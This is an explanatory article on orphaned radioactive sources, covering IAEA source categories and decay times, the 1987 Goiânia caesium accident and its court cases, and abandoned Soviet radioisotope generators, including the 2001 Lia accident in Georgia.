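# Orphaned radioactive sources and what they teach about dangerous technology that outlives its operators

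## What is an orphaned radioactive source, and how long does it stay dangerous?

A sealed source is radioactive material permanently enclosed in a capsule or bonded in solid form. Hospitals, factories, oil companies and laboratories use them because a small lump of caesium or cobalt gives off penetrating radiation for years without a power supply. An orphan source is a radioactive source outside regulatory control, either because no regulator ever recorded it or because someone abandoned, lost, misplaced or stole it, or passed it on without authorisation.

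A typical sealed source looks like a small, harmless piece of metal, according to *Disused sources* from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations-linked body that issues safety guidance on radioactive sources. That appearance is a large part of the problem when one turns up in a scrapyard. Physics Today reports that the IAEA counted 4,626 incidents involving nuclear or other radioactive material outside regulatory control between 1993 and the end of 2025, a total that includes smuggling and attempted sales as well as losses.

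Cancer treatment is probably the best-known use. A teletherapy unit holds a strong source, usually cobalt-60 but caesium-137 in some older machines, inside a heavy metal head with an opening that lets a beam out towards the tumour. Richer countries are replacing these units with newer technology, but the National Academies' *Managing the Risks and Benefits of Radioactive Sources* (2024) notes that they are still widely used in many low- and middle-income countries.

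Industrial gauges mostly need far weaker sources. A gauge mounted across a pipe or a moving sheet of paper sends radiation through to a detector on the far side, and the reading drops as the material gets thicker or denser. The same method shows how full a closed tank is. Technicians inspect welds with industrial radiography, which works much like a medical X-ray. They put a source, often iridium-192, on one side of a pipe and film or a detector on the other, and a crack or void shows up as a dark patch. The equipment is portable because technicians have to take it to the weld, and that makes it easy to lose.

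Remote power differs from the other uses because it relies on the heat of decay rather than a beam of radiation. A radioisotope thermoelectric generator, or RTG, turns that heat into electricity with no moving parts, which suits a beacon that nobody visits for months at a time. The US National Academies' 2021 survey, *Radioactive Source Uses, Risks, and Control*, lists land-based RTGs as the only major use of very strong sources to have disappeared since 2008, though spacecraft still carry RTGs.

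### What the capsule does and what the shielding does

The capsule keeps the radioactive material from getting out, but it does little to stop gamma rays, which pass easily through thin steel. Stopping them takes thick shielding made of lead or a similarly dense metal.

The teletherapy machine that later contaminated part of the Brazilian city of Goiânia had both. The IAEA's *The Radiological Accident in Goiania* (1988) describes its source as 93 grams of caesium chloride, a salt, pressed into a solid lump inside two stainless steel capsules, with a third capsule of standard dimensions around them. The steel was only 1 mm thick where the beam came out. The assembly sat in a wheel of lead and steel within the shielded head. A motor turned the wheel to line the source up with the opening, and a spring turned it back if the power failed, but the machine had no comparable defence against someone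 taking the wheel out.

Without its shielding, the source delivered 4.56 gray per hour at a distance of one metre. A gray is one joule of absorbed energy per kilogram of tissue. The sievert, the other common unit of dose, weights the absorbed energy for its biological effect, but for gamma rays the two numbers are about the same. The four people who died after the Goiânia accident had absorbed an estimated 4.5 to 6 gray, roughly what an hour at one metre would give. Doubling the distance cuts the dose rate to about a quarter, so ten metres away the rate would have been under 0.05 gray per hour. A hand around the capsule, only a few centimetres from the caesium, would have received more than a thousand gray per hour.

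All of this is external exposure. It ends when the person walks away or someone puts the shield back, and it leaves nothing radioactive on skin or clothes. Once the capsule breaks, the radioactive material can also cause contamination by getting onto hands and floors and into food and lungs, and people can carry it home. Someone who has swallowed caesium is still exposed after leaving the source.

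How bad the contamination gets depends heavily on the source's chemistry. Caesium chloride spreads easily because it dissolves in water and crumbles to powder. Cobalt-60 usually comes as solid metal pellets, which can irradiate a bystander just as badly but spread much less readily. The National Academies report that governments have singled out caesium chloride for this reason and that many are trying to reduce its use.

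### Who is supposed to have it

Normally, a source has a named keeper at every stage. A manufacturer makes it, and an importer brings it into the country with the regulator's approval. A licensee, the person or organisation legally responsible for the source, then keeps and uses it under stated conditions, while the regulator records its location and sends inspectors. At the end of its use, the source goes back to a manufacturer or to a storage or disposal site.

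The Goiânia source started out this way. Brazil's nuclear commission approved its import on 17 June 1971 and licensed the clinic. The licence made a physicist and a physician jointly responsible for meeting its terms, which included telling the commission about any significant change to the equipment or premises.

The chain depends on that duty to report, and modern registers have made it stricter for the strongest sources. Canadian licensees must report a domestic transfer 24 hours beforehand, an export seven days beforehand and a receipt within two days, according to the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's *National Sealed Source Registry and Sealed Source Tracking System Report for 2024* (2025). Inspectors then compare the register with the sources licensees hold. In 2024 they made 99 such checks and found two mismatches. The United States tracks its strongest sources from manufacture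 or import until disposal, export or sufficient decay, and requires licensees to reconcile their stock with the register every year.

A disused source is one that its holder no longer uses, and does not intend to use, for the licensed purpose. It is not yet an orphan and may be well looked after. Australian bodies reported holding 17,380 disused sources in a 2024 inventory, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Disused sealed sources*, and each of those had a keeper able to report it. But the IAEA warns that the risk of abandonment rises once a source falls out of use. The source brings in no income but still needs guarding, and staff who remember what it is retire or change jobs. Registers don't always show that a source has fallen out of use. The US regulator does not ask licensees whether a source is in use or in long-term storage, so the two can look the same in its system.

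The same gap makes it hard to say how many sources are in use. The best figures are national counts of recorded sources, which include both working and idle ones. Canada had 190,726 recorded sources at the end of 2024, including 86,485 in the two most dangerous of the IAEA's five categories. The United States was tracking about 80,000 in those two categories in February 2021.

Scaling Canada's total up by population would give a misleading estimate for the world. Canada is a major producer, recording 14,711 newly made sources and about 16,000 exports in 2024, so part of its total is probably stock waiting to ship. A single machine may also hold many sources.

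There is no reliable worldwide count of radioactive sources. The 2016 *Radiological Security Progress Report* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit, reports that the materials of most concern are at thousands of sites in more than 100 countries. Adding up national registers would not give a reliable total, because many jurisdictions appear to lack one. In 2020 NTI found no active register in almost two-thirds of the 176 it examined. That share may be too high, because NTI did not count the US system as an active register, for reasons the National Academies could not establish. Even good registers have given unexpected totals. The US database held about 40,000 high-risk sources when reporting was voluntary and about 60,000 in 2009, the first year of compulsory reporting, partly because the new system also included Department of Energy sources.

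### How fast the danger fades

Activity is the number of radioactive decays per second. One becquerel (Bq) is one decay per second and one terabecquerel (TBq) is a trillion. Older and American documents often use the curie, which is 0.037 TBq. The half-life is the time in which half of the material decays, and with it half of the activity goes. It can't be hurried or slowed by anything a keeper does. If A0 is the activity at the start, T the half-life and t the time elapsed, the activity left is

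A = A0 × 2^(−t/T)

The Goiânia source had an activity of 74 TBq in 1971. Caesium-137 has a half-life of about 30 years, so the formula gives 74 × 2^(−16/30), or about 51 TBq, after 16 years. This agrees with the IAEA figure of 50.9 TBq for September 1987. In that time, which was longer than the machine's whole working life, the source had lost less than a third of its activity.

By the IAEA's measure, a source stops being dangerous when its activity falls below its D-value, the level above which an uncontrolled source of that material can cause severe injury, meaning death or permanent harm that reduces a person's quality of life. The D-value is 0.1 TBq for caesium-137 and 1 TBq for strontium-90. The IAEA's 2005 safety guide, *Categorization of Radioactive Sources*, gives these values. It was still the current edition in March 2025, and *Safety Standards in development* (2025), a list of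 IAEA standards being drafted or revised, compiled by the German technical institute GRS, lists no replacement.

The IAEA based each number on two groups of imagined accidents. In the first, somebody carries the bare source in a hand for an hour or in a pocket for ten hours, or it lies in a room for days to weeks. In the second, fire, an explosion or human action scatters the material, and people breathe it in, swallow it or get it on their skin. The IAEA calculated the activity at which each group of accidents would cause severe injury and used the lower figure. One of its thresholds, for a source too big to carry, is a dose of 1 gray to the bone marrow over 100 hours at one metre. A caesium-137 source of exactly 0.1 TBq would deliver about 0.9 gray in that time, which is close to the threshold.

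Dividing a source's activity by its D-value gives a ratio that allows comparison between very different materials. The IAEA uses it to sort sources into five categories:

| Category | Activity ÷ D-value | Typical uses | Danger of being close to the bare source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 or more | RTGs, teletherapy units, large irradiators | Probably fatal within minutes to an hour |
| 2 | 10 to 1,000 | Weld inspection | Possibly fatal within hours to days |
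| 3 | 1 to 10 | Stronger industrial gauges, oil-well logging | Permanent injury after some hours of handling; death unlikely |
| 4 | 0.01 to 1 | Weaker industrial gauges | Permanent injury very unlikely |
| 5 | Below 0.01 | Some eye implants, laboratory instruments | No permanent injury |

US rules use these thresholds. For caesium-137, they are 100 TBq and 1 TBq (FindLaw, 2025), exactly 1,000 and 10 times the D-value.

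The IAEA doesn't assign categories by the ratio alone. A typical strontium RTG in the guide contains 740 TBq, which would put it in Category 2, but the IAEA places every RTG in Category 1 because they tend to be left unattended in remote places. It also moved some weaker weld-inspection sources from Category 3 up to Category 2 because of the number of accidents in that trade. The Goiânia source had a ratio of 740 when new and 509 by 1987, both too low for Category 1, but it was a teletherapy source, and the IAEA places teletherapy in Category 1.

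Rearranging the decay formula gives the time a source needs to fall to its D-value:

t = T × log₂(A0 ÷ D)

For the 50.9 TBq in Goiânia that is 30 × log₂(509), or about 270 years. For a strontium generator of 1,295 TBq it is 29 × log₂(1,295), about 300 years. Other materials behave very differently:

| Source | Activity (TBq) | D-value (TBq) | Half-life | Time to reach the D-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
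| Caesium-137, Goiânia in 1987 | 50.9 | 0.1 | 30 years | about 270 years |
| Strontium-90 generator | 1,295 | 1 | 29 years | about 300 years |
| Cobalt-60, typical teletherapy unit | 150 | 0.03 | 5.3 years | about 65 years |
| Iridium-192, at the upper limit of Category 2 | 80 | 0.08 | 74 days | about 2 years |

How long a source stays dangerous depends mostly on its half-life. Doubling the activity adds only one more half-life to that time, so the largest strontium RTG in the guide, with some 75 times the activity of the smallest, stays dangerous for about 420 years rather than 240. A missing iridium source is dangerous for months, perhaps a couple of years, but a missing caesium source will still be dangerous to people not yet born.

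A source can still do harm after it decays below its D-value. The IAEA based the D-value on severe early injury, without calculating the risk of later cancers or including the cost of cleanup. In 2019 contractors removing a caesium irradiator from a University of Washington building in Seattle released about 0.037 TBq, a little over a third of the D-value. The release contaminated thirteen people, none with a dose above 0.55 millisievert, which is less than most people get from nature in a year. The National Academies nevertheless put the projected bill at more than $100 million, and over 200 researchers and laboratory staff had to move out. A caesium source that has just dropped to its D-value will stay in Category 4 for another 200 years.

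A working life of 10 to 20 years is short compared with these spans. The Goiânia clinic had its caesium machine for about 14 years before moving out and leaving it behind. Delhi University bought a cobalt irradiator in 1968, stopped using it in 1985 and auctioned it as scrap in 2010. Caesium and strontium sources stay hazardous for roughly 15 to 30 times their working life. At the rate caesium decays, the Goiânia source would have needed a keeper until about 2257. A private clinic or a small firm cannot be expected to last nearly that long, so safe custody depends on the licensee handing the source to a longer-lived organisation while the licensee still exists and has the money.

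## How did a licensed cancer-treatment machine contaminate part of Goiânia?

Goiânia, the capital of the state of Goiás in central Brazil, had about a million inhabitants in 1987. That September, two scrap collectors took the caesium source out of a teletherapy unit that a private clinic had left in a half-demolished building. Over the next two weeks the caesium spread through houses, scrapyards and people's bodies, and four people died. The clinic had been properly licensed, and its licence required it to report the kind of change that made the accident possible.

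### Who was supposed to be checking

Regulation was fairly strict at first. Brazil's National Nuclear Energy Commission (CNEN) licensed only organisations whose staff had passed its radiation protection examinations. It reviewed building plans and emergency arrangements in advance, then inspected the finished rooms before treatment could begin. The Instituto Goiano de Radioterapia, the clinic in Goiânia, went through this procedure in the early 1970s. Under its licence, a physicist and one of the clinic's partner physicians were answerable to CNEN.

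From then on CNEN depended heavily on what the clinic reported, because other agencies took over routine inspection. A law of July 1975 made the federal health ministry responsible for inspecting medical facilities, and a decree of January 1976 passed that responsibility to the state health departments. According to the IAEA's 1988 report, some states inspected more thoroughly than others.

The Ministério Público Federal's *Denúncia* (1987), the federal prosecutors' indictment, quotes a CNEN resolution of December 1984 that required installations ending their activities to apply to cancel their authorisation and say where their radioactive material would go. The clinic moved out a year later without doing so.

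### Twenty-one months in an empty building

By then the caesium machine was disused, though someone was still responsible for it. The physicist who took over in April 1985 said that the clinic had not used it since he arrived. According to the prosecutors' closing arguments, the Ministério Público Federal's *Alegações finais* (1989), it had been idle for about ten years, apart from occasional loans to another hospital without CNEN's approval.

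The clinic's building stood on land owned by a charity hospital, which was in a legal dispute with the doctor who owned the building. The hospital sold the land to IPASGO, the state's social security institute for civil servants, and the pressure on the clinic to leave grew. The clinic's partners borrowed money, built new premises nearby and moved in December 1985, taking their cobalt machine but leaving the caesium one. The IAEA mentions a dispute over who owned the clinic's contents. According to the criminal judgment, Justiça Federal's *Sentença nº 720/92* (1992), one of the partners said at his trial that they left the caesium machine because money was short and meant to fetch it when their finances improved.

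Several people entered the old building before the scrap collectors did. Two doctors kept consulting rooms there into the second half of 1986. One of the clinic's owners testified that he had kept guards on the site until early 1987, when IPASGO's guards took over. Two court officers went in on 6 April 1987 and certified that the place was abandoned. On 4 May, builders working for a former partner stripped out the roof tiles, doors and windows, and the military police stopped him from keeping them. In June, the clinic's physicist came back with a technician to take parts for the cobalt machine. He found doors missing and the caesium unit partly dismantled, and according to the judge he did nothing about it. In August, a taxi driver who used the ruin as a toilet noticed a large machine behind a broken door.

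Apart from the physicist, probably few of these visitors knew what the machine was. Police experts who examined the building after the accident found no radiation warning sign.

Wikipedia's *Goiânia accident* repeats a different version, in which one of the owners warned IPASGO's president about the source and the owners wrote several letters to CNEN. The court record contradicts the part about the letters, since two of the three owners admitted that they had not told CNEN in writing about leaving the source behind.

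### Sixteen days in September

The scrap collectors had heard rumours that the ruin held valuable equipment. They used simple tools to remove the machine's rotating assembly, which held the source, and on 13 September they took it by wheelbarrow to a house half a kilometre away. The capsule was presumably still intact, since CNEN's team later found no contamination at the clinic. But the beam escaped unshielded through the opening in the assembly, and both men were vomiting that same day. One saw a doctor, who diagnosed an allergic reaction to bad food.

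The other man kept working on the assembly under a mango tree in his garden. He pushed a screwdriver through the capsule's thin steel window, scooped out some of the contents and tried to light them, thinking they might be gunpowder. On 18 September he sold the pieces to a scrap dealer. That night the dealer saw a blue glow coming from the capsule. He thought the powder might be valuable, or even supernatural, and took it into his house.

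Neighbours and relatives came to look at it over the next three days. A friend prised out fragments the size of rice grains, and the dealer gave others to his family. Several people rubbed the powder on their skin like carnival glitter. Two of the dealer's employees, aged 22 and 18, worked to extract the lead from the remnants. On 24 September the dealer's brother took some fragments home and put them on the table during a meal, and his six-year-old daughter handled them while eating.

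She took in an estimated 1 billion becquerels, about one fifty-thousandth of the source, or less than two milligrams of caesium chloride. By the time she died a month later, the caesium had given her an internal dose of about 4 gray.

By now several people were ill, and doctors were still diagnosing allergies and tropical diseases. The dealer's wife connected the illnesses with the powder. Her husband had already sold the remnants to another scrapyard, so on 28 September she went there with one of his employees, had them put in a bag and took it by bus to the city's public health department. She told a doctor that it was "killing her family". The employee had carried the bag on his shoulder and developed a radiation burn. The doctor left the bag on his desk for some time before moving it to a chair in the courtyard.

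The same day, a doctor at the Tropical Diseases Hospital began to suspect radiation. A medical physicist happened to be visiting Goiânia, and on the morning of 29 September he borrowed a detector from a government office that prospected for uranium. Its needle hit the top of the scale, 30 microgray per hour, well before he reached the health department, so he assumed it was broken and went back for another. He reached the department at 10:20, just in time to talk the fire brigade out of throwing the bag into a river.

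The remnants in the bag produced a dose rate of 0.4 sievert per hour at one metre, more than 13,000 times the most his detector could show. Even so, that dose rate meant the bag held less than a tenth of the caesium, and the rest was spread around the city.

State officials needed some persuading, but they reached CNEN by mid-afternoon, and its first team landed at 12:30 a.m. The next day they used a small crane to lower a length of sewer pipe over the courtyard wall and around the chair, then pumped concrete into the pipe until it was full.

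The IAEA notes that doctors often miss radiation injuries and elsewhere have mistaken them for insect bites, snake bites and viral infections. It recommended teaching the Goiânia case to health workers. In Goiânia, sixteen days passed between the first vomiting and the first radiation measurement, and all four people who died were exposed during that time.

### Why the chemistry mattered

The IAEA thinks the accident would have gone differently with another material, because the caesium chloride was soluble and glowed. It compares Goiânia with a 1983 accident in Ciudad Juárez, Mexico, which involved metallic cobalt and killed nobody. People in Goiânia wanted to keep the powder and share it because it glowed. The glow probably came from moisture in the salt, and American specialists saw it again in early 1988 when they opened a similar capsule.

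The caesium's solubility made the contamination hard to contain. Heavy rain fell on 21 and 23 September, and the response teams expected the rain to have washed the caesium into the clay soil or down the drains. But hot weather dried the ground, and the wind lifted contaminated dust onto the roofs. In some houses the roof became the main source of radiation indoors. Vacuuming and high-pressure washing cut the dose rate by only about 20%, and workers had to take the roofs off two houses.

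The salt was just as troublesome inside the body. After nurses scrubbed patients' skin clean, some patients contaminated it again by sweating. Doctors gave at least 46 people Prussian Blue, a pigment that speeds up the removal of caesium through the gut. The body normally excretes about 80% of the caesium it loses in urine and 20% in faeces, and in some patients the drug reversed that ratio. When one man stopped taking it, the time his body took to lose half its caesium returned to the usual 100 days or so.

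The response team had no record of the source's chemical form. A senior CNEN specialist inferred from how far the contamination had spread that it was probably a caesium salt, since solid cobalt could not have travelled so easily. The IAEA recommended that regulators consider a source's chemistry before they license its manufacture. The same concern also lies behind later efforts to replace caesium chloride. In 1988 there was no easy substitute, because the non-dispersible glass used in many weaker caesium sources could not hold caesium at the concentration a radiotherapy machine needed.

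### What the accident cost

CNEN's staff checked about 112,000 people, many of them at the city's Olympic stadium, and found that 249 were contaminated. Of those, 129 had caesium inside their bodies. Twenty people needed hospital treatment and 28 suffered radiation burns. The dealer's wife, his six-year-old niece and the two young employees died between 23 and 28 October. The dealer survived a larger estimated dose than theirs, 7 gray, possibly because he spent more time out of the house and received the dose in smaller portions.

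Brazil asked for foreign help under a 1986 convention on nuclear and radiological emergencies. According to the IAEA's *Goiania, ten years later* (1998), this was the convention's first use.

Fear spread far beyond the contaminated areas. *The Cs-137 radiological accident in Goiânia, Brazil* (Barretto and da Fonseca, 2023) describes residents leaving for other cities, where they were not always welcome. Barretto and da Fonseca had surveyed Goiânia's whole urban area, about 67 square kilometres, from a police helicopter with improvised detectors, and found only one hot spot that the ground teams had missed.

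Later health effects are harder to count than early deaths. The IAEA's *Dosimetric and medical aspects of the radiological accident in Goiania in 1987* (1998) brings together ten years of medical follow-up. In the first months, doctors tracked chromosome damage in the blood cells of six people, and in two of the most heavily contaminated, the damage kept rising for three months. Cancers could take decades to appear, and among only 249 contaminated people, most with small doses, a modest increase would be very hard to tell from chance.

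About 550 workers took part in the clean-up in the city. They found significant contamination in 85 houses, demolished seven houses and dug up the topsoil around the worst sites. This produced 3,500 cubic metres of waste, which took 275 lorry loads to move. The caesium chloride had filled about 31 cubic centimetres, roughly two tablespoons, so the waste had more than a hundred million times its volume.

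Much of that expansion came from the limits the authorities chose. The visiting physicist set the first one on the spot. A radiation worker could receive 50 millisievert a year, or 25 microsievert per hour over some 2,000 working hours, and he took a tenth of that as the limit for residents. Anyone whose home exceeded 2.5 microsievert per hour had to leave. CNEN relaxed the figure to 10 after about a week but still aimed to keep residents below 5 millisievert a year. International guidance did not normally contemplate evacuation below 50. (The IAEA's own magazine summary, *Radiation sources*, prints the hourly limits in millisievert, which makes them a thousand times too high.)

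The clean-up limits for soil and houses were based on the same 5 millisievert figure. The IAEA attributes the large volume of waste directly to these limits and says that political and social pressure made them far stricter than a cost-benefit analysis would have. The strict limits may have raised public confidence somewhat, but not enough for people to accept the waste. Opposition to storing it in Goiânia, or anywhere in the state, delayed the choice of even a temporary site, and the heaviest decontamination work could not start until mid-November.

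CNEN then estimated that it had recovered about 44 of the original 50.9 TBq of caesium, based on dose rates outside the waste packages and the caesium accounted for at the naval hospital that treated the worst cases. Newspapers objected that hundreds of curies might still be loose. The shortfall of about 7 TBq is some 70 times the D-value for caesium, so in one piece it would have been very dangerous. But the estimate's margin of error was wide enough that CNEN might have recovered the whole source. The IAEA based its judgement that no significant hazard remained mainly on measurements in the city, including more than 1,300 of soil, plants, water and air.

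### The court cases

Prosecutors charged the clinic's three owners, all doctors, along with its physicist and the former partner on 30 November 1987. In July 1992 Brazil's federal court convicted the owners and the physicist of negligent homicide and negligent bodily injury. It acquitted the former partner because he had left the firm and did not know that the source was still in the building. The other four each received three years' detention, the maximum for negligent homicide. The judge replaced this with community service and a three-year ban from their professions, and added a fine.

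The defence had argued that the owners had not abandoned the source, citing the guards and the clinic's money troubles. The judge answered that guards would have prevented the theft if any had been there at the time, and that he could not believe the financial difficulties had lasted 21 months. If the clinic had taken the machine along, even just to leave it idle at the new address, nothing would have happened.

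The victims' claims took much longer. A 1996 federal law created a special pension for them, but processing was so slow that in 2009 prosecutors recommended a limit of 60 days per claim, according to the Ministério Público Federal's *Inicial de ação civil pública* (2010). That petition opened a lawsuit against the federal government and the state. According to the Justiça Federal's *Sentença* (2010), the prosecutors alleged that both had failed in their constitutional duty to provide medical care and deal with pension requests. In February 2011, more than 23 years after the accident, the prosecutors appealed against the judgment in the Ministério Público Federal's *Apelação com pedido de antecipação liminar da tutela recursal* (2011).

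Since 2020, more than 140 members of Goiás's state military forces have won promotion for bravery during the accident, most of them through the courts, according to O Popular's *Mais de 140 militares foram promovidos desde 2020 por bravura*. The state government has tried to tighten the criteria, citing a CNEN note that some of the places where they served were not contaminated.

### Whose failure was it?

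The IAEA's 1988 report places responsibility for a source firmly on the people licensed to hold it. It says regulation can only check how well the licensee manages the source, not take the licensee's place. The facts support much of this. The owners and the physicist were specialists who knew the danger and the rules, and writing to CNEN would have taken them almost no effort. In their 1987 indictment, the prosecutors treated CNEN almost as another victim, arguing that the clinic's silence had prevented it from doing its job.

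However, the IAEA was not fully independent of CNEN, the regulator it was judging. The two organised the review jointly, and the IAEA's report relies mainly on information from experts the Brazilian government chose.

Brazil's Superior Court of Justice (STJ) later also held the federal government liable for failing to inspect. The judge who led the case, Herman Benjamin, cited a 1978 decree that made the health ministry responsible for inspection programmes covering radiotherapy equipment. Such a programme, he said, would have made it possible to remove the capsule safely. A lower court had also found that CNEN's installations department failed to alert the state health department. On this view, the federal government still had to make sure inspections were carried out after delegating them to the states.

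An inspection might not have prevented the accident, but there was plenty of time for one. The caesium machine had been idle for months, if not longer, before the clinic moved, and it then sat in the old building for 21 more months. The clinic had also moved its cobalt machine before CNEN approved the new rooms, so an inspector at either address could have found something to question. One of the owners told the court that they would have removed the source if any authority had ordered it. That claim was convenient for a defendant, but it was untested because no authority had given the order.

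These two views are compatible. The licensees broke a clear duty, and the regulatory system had no reliable way to detect the breach. After installation, CNEN relied mainly on licensees' reports, and a clinic that abandons a source is unlikely to report it.

The IAEA partly acknowledged this in its own recommendations. It suggested that holders of strong sources might have to notify the regulator every time they checked a source, for instance with a machine-readable postcard, instead of just keeping a record for inspectors. The regulator would then know from a missing card that something might be wrong. The IAEA wanted the cost assessed first, and a licensee could send in false cards. But the Goiânia clinic stopped reporting on the caesium machine rather than lying to CNEN about it. If cards had been due once a year, CNEN would have had a reason to call by the end of 1986, about nine months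 before the scrap collectors came.

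## What happened to the radioactive devices the Soviet Union left behind?

The Soviet Union left about 1,000 radioisotope thermoelectric generators (RTGs) in Russia, most of them along the Arctic coast, and a few dozen more in the other former republics. They used the heat from strong radioactive sources to power lighthouses, radio beacons and weather stations far from any electricity supply. Soviet troops also left smaller sources at a training site in Georgia.

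### How the generators worked

The strontium-90 inside an RTG decays to yttrium-90, which decays in turn with a half-life of 64 hours. Both give off beta particles, fast electrons that heat the core and the metal around it as they stop. Semiconductor elements sit between the hot core and a finned cooler, and the temperature difference drives a current through them. The most common model, the Beta-M, weighed 560 kg and turned 230 watts of heat into 10 watts of electricity, according to Alimov (2005), a working paper for the Norwegian environmental group Bellona.

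The makers put the strontium into pellets of strontium titanate, a ceramic that barely dissolves in water and melts only at about 2,060°C. They sealed the pellets in a double welded capsule and surrounded it with a heavy shield of depleted uranium, tungsten or lead, because beta particles produce X-rays when they slow down in metal. *Assessment of environmental, health and safety consequences of decommissioning radioisotope thermal generators* (Standring, Selnæs and colleagues, 2005), a report for Norway's radiation protection authority, gives a reading of 12 microsievert per hour at the surface of an intact unit. At that rate, someone would have to stand right beside it for more than 80 hours to receive 1 millisievert, the yearly limit for members of the public. A bare core gives 1 to 2 sievert per hour at one metre.

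The Soviet radioisotope thermoelectric generators (RTGs) were designed to last 10 to 20 years, and by 2005 every one in Russia was more than ten years old. Their heat output falls by about a fifth every ten years as the strontium decays, but the cores stay dangerous for centuries.

Designers built the generators to withstand fire, seawater and impacts, but not deliberate dismantling. Some Beta-M casings were screwed together instead of welded, so thieves could take them apart on the spot with crowbars and hammers. About 700 of Russia's RTGs were Beta-Ms. Alexander Agapov, a deputy minister of atomic energy, acknowledged in 2003 that the generators weren't vandal-proof and that burying them might have made more sense.

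### How the owners lost track

No single organisation was in charge of the generators. Alimov counts 535 owned by the defence ministry and about 380 by the transport ministry, while the weather service owned others. Russia's civilian nuclear regulator fully controlled only the transport ministry's units. A 1999 decree let it license the military ones, but military bodies checked them, and civilian inspectors often could not get in.

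The factory in Narva, Estonia, stopped making RTGs in the early 1990s, and its successor company told Bellona that it had no information on exactly where the units had gone. The organisation that installed RTGs in the 1960s had closed. VNIITFA, the Moscow institute that had designed the generators, eventually began collecting the missing information on its own initiative.

Its specialists inspected 104 of the transport ministry's sites in 2001 and 2002. They inspected none on the Arctic shore of Chukotka, in Russia's far north-east, because nobody had signed a contract for the work. Regulators found that some RTGs in the Far East had gone more than ten years without an inspection. Most sites had no fence, and many had no radiation sign. In 2003, inspectors at the Kuvekvyn lighthouse in Chukotka could not find its Beta-M. They concluded that it had either sunk into the sand during a storm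 or been stolen.

Money was part of the problem, as it had been in Goiânia. Agapov said the operators did not want to pay to shut down and remove the generators.

Neglect also exposed the cores to hazards that the ceramic was supposed to withstand. At one cape in Chukotka, the installers had put an RTG three metres from the edge of a 100-metre drop. In Yakutia, two units sank 20 metres into thawing permafrost. VNIITFA stated in 2003 that no strontium capsule had ever lost its seal. But that summer, inspectors at Cape Navarin in Chukotka found an RTG in ruins, with a high dose rate at its surface. When they returned in July 2004, the dose rate was almost six times higher and strontium was leaking out. The institute's director attributed the damage to an unidentified internal cause. This is the only confirmed leak that Alimov describes, so the ceramic probably held nearly everywhere else, but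 the designers had been too confident.

### Stripped for scrap

The thieves who broke into Russian lighthouses wanted the metal around the radioactive core, unlike the people in Goiânia, who wanted the glowing powder. The thieves usually left the core behind, and Standring and colleagues suggest that some may not have known it was there.

In 1999 the stripped core of a radioisotope thermoelectric generator turned up at a bus stop in Kingisepp, a town west of St Petersburg. The reported dose rate at its surface was 10 sievert per hour, enough to kill someone within about half an hour. That reading is probably too low for a bare core, since Alimov gives 4 to 8 sievert per hour at half a metre. In the summer of 2001, four people went to hospital with radiation injuries after trying to dismantle a lighthouse generator near Kandalaksha, in the Murmansk region. They had meant to sell the metal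 and did not know the lighthouse contained a radioactive source.

Thieves on the Gulf of Finland removed about 500 kg of stainless steel, aluminium and lead from another generator and threw the core onto the sea ice. The hot core melted through the ice, and a recovery team picked it up intact from the seabed near the shore on 28 March 2003. That November, Northern Fleet staff found two more stripped generators on consecutive days in the Kola Fjord, near Murmansk, with the strontium lying close by.

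Thieves targeted RTGs for the metal shielding that made the devices safe to stand next to. They discarded the radioactive cores, which endangered anyone who came across them. An unshielded strontium core is also warm, which makes it attractive to people in a northern winter.

### The night in the forest near Lia

Georgia received eight Beta-M generators in the early 1980s. They stood in pairs at four relay sites in the mountains and powered a radio link between a hydroelectric station on the Enguri river and another under construction at Hudoni. After work at Hudoni stopped, the link had no purpose and nobody looked after the generators, according to the IAEA's *The Radiological Accident in Lia, Georgia* (2014). By the end of the 1990s, somebody had taken them apart and removed the cores.

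Two of the cores turned up near one village in 1998 and two more near another in 1999. The authorities put all four in storage, and nobody who had been near them appeared to have received a high dose. Investigators established how many generators there had been only after the accident in 2001. With a delivery list, the authorities would have known in 1998 that six more cores were missing.

On 2 December 2001, three men from the village of Lia were collecting firewood when they found two metal cylinders on a forest path. Each was about 10 by 15 cm and weighed 8 to 10 kg. The snow had melted for a metre around the cylinders, and the wet ground was steaming. One of the men picked up a cylinder and dropped it at once because it was so hot. It was getting dark, and they wanted to load their wood in the morning, so they decided to stay the night and use the cylinders as heaters. They carried the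 cylinders on wires to a large rock, lit a fire, and settled down between the two heat sources, with their backs to the cylinders. Two of the men spent an hour or more lying about 10 cm from the hot metal.

About three hours after finding the cylinders, they began to vomit, and the vomiting went on all night. In the morning they were too weak to load more than half of the wood.

The exact sequence of events remains uncertain. None of the men had a watch, and according to one interview, two of them carried a source on their backs for several hours. The IAEA calculated that a core held against a winter coat would give the skin of the back an average of 12 sievert per hour. Two hours at that rate would give 24 sievert, which agrees with the 20 to 25 gray that French specialists calculated for one man's back. Chromosome damage in the men's blood indicated much lower whole-body doses of 1.3, 3.1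 and 4.4 gray.

The man with the highest dose saw the village doctor on 4 December but did not mention the cylinders. The doctor suspected poisoning and gave him a drip and an allergy drug, and he felt better within a day. Early radiation sickness often fades like this before the serious damage shows. In mid-December, two of the men felt their backs burning. The third already had a swollen hand that he could not close. After he heard about the others' symptoms, his wife and another man's brother went to a local policeman, who told them to try the hospital. The men were admitted there on 22 December, 20 days after the exposure, and doctors diagnosed radiation sickness the same day.

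The man with the injured hand left hospital in January. Surgeons in Paris gave the second man an artificial skin graft and five grafts of his own skin. They placed the last of these over tissue they had moved from his abdomen to his back, and he went home in April 2003. The third man died in May 2004 after long treatment in Moscow.

### Forty seconds at a time

Recovering the two cores took several attempts. Snow and a bad road kept a Georgian team from reaching them on 23 December. The team found them on 29 December, but another attempt with IAEA experts failed in early January. The successful expedition set out on 2 February 2002 and took three and a half hours to cover the last 18 km.

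The workers could not wear enough lead to stop the radiation, so their protection came from distance and speed. Each core gave about 0.6 sievert per hour at one metre. The planners set a limit of 20 millisievert per person, which gave a maximum working time at that distance of

t = 0.02 Sv ÷ 0.6 Sv/h = 1/30 hour, or 120 seconds

The recovery team cut each worker's turn to 40 seconds to leave a safety margin. They trained 41 people at a mock-up of the site, had two-metre tongs made, and mounted a 5.5-tonne lead container on an old army truck. During the recovery, one worker drew a core into a carrying vessel, two others took it to the truck, and two more lowered it into the lead container. The leader stopped each turn after 40 seconds, and the next person took over. The transfer took 20 minutes, and the highest recorded dose was 1.16 millisieverts, a small fraction of the limit.

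A tarpaulin meant to hide the container from worried villagers, however, scattered radiation back onto the workers closing the lid. The container also stood on a slope, so workers had to go right up to it and tilt the lid by hand.

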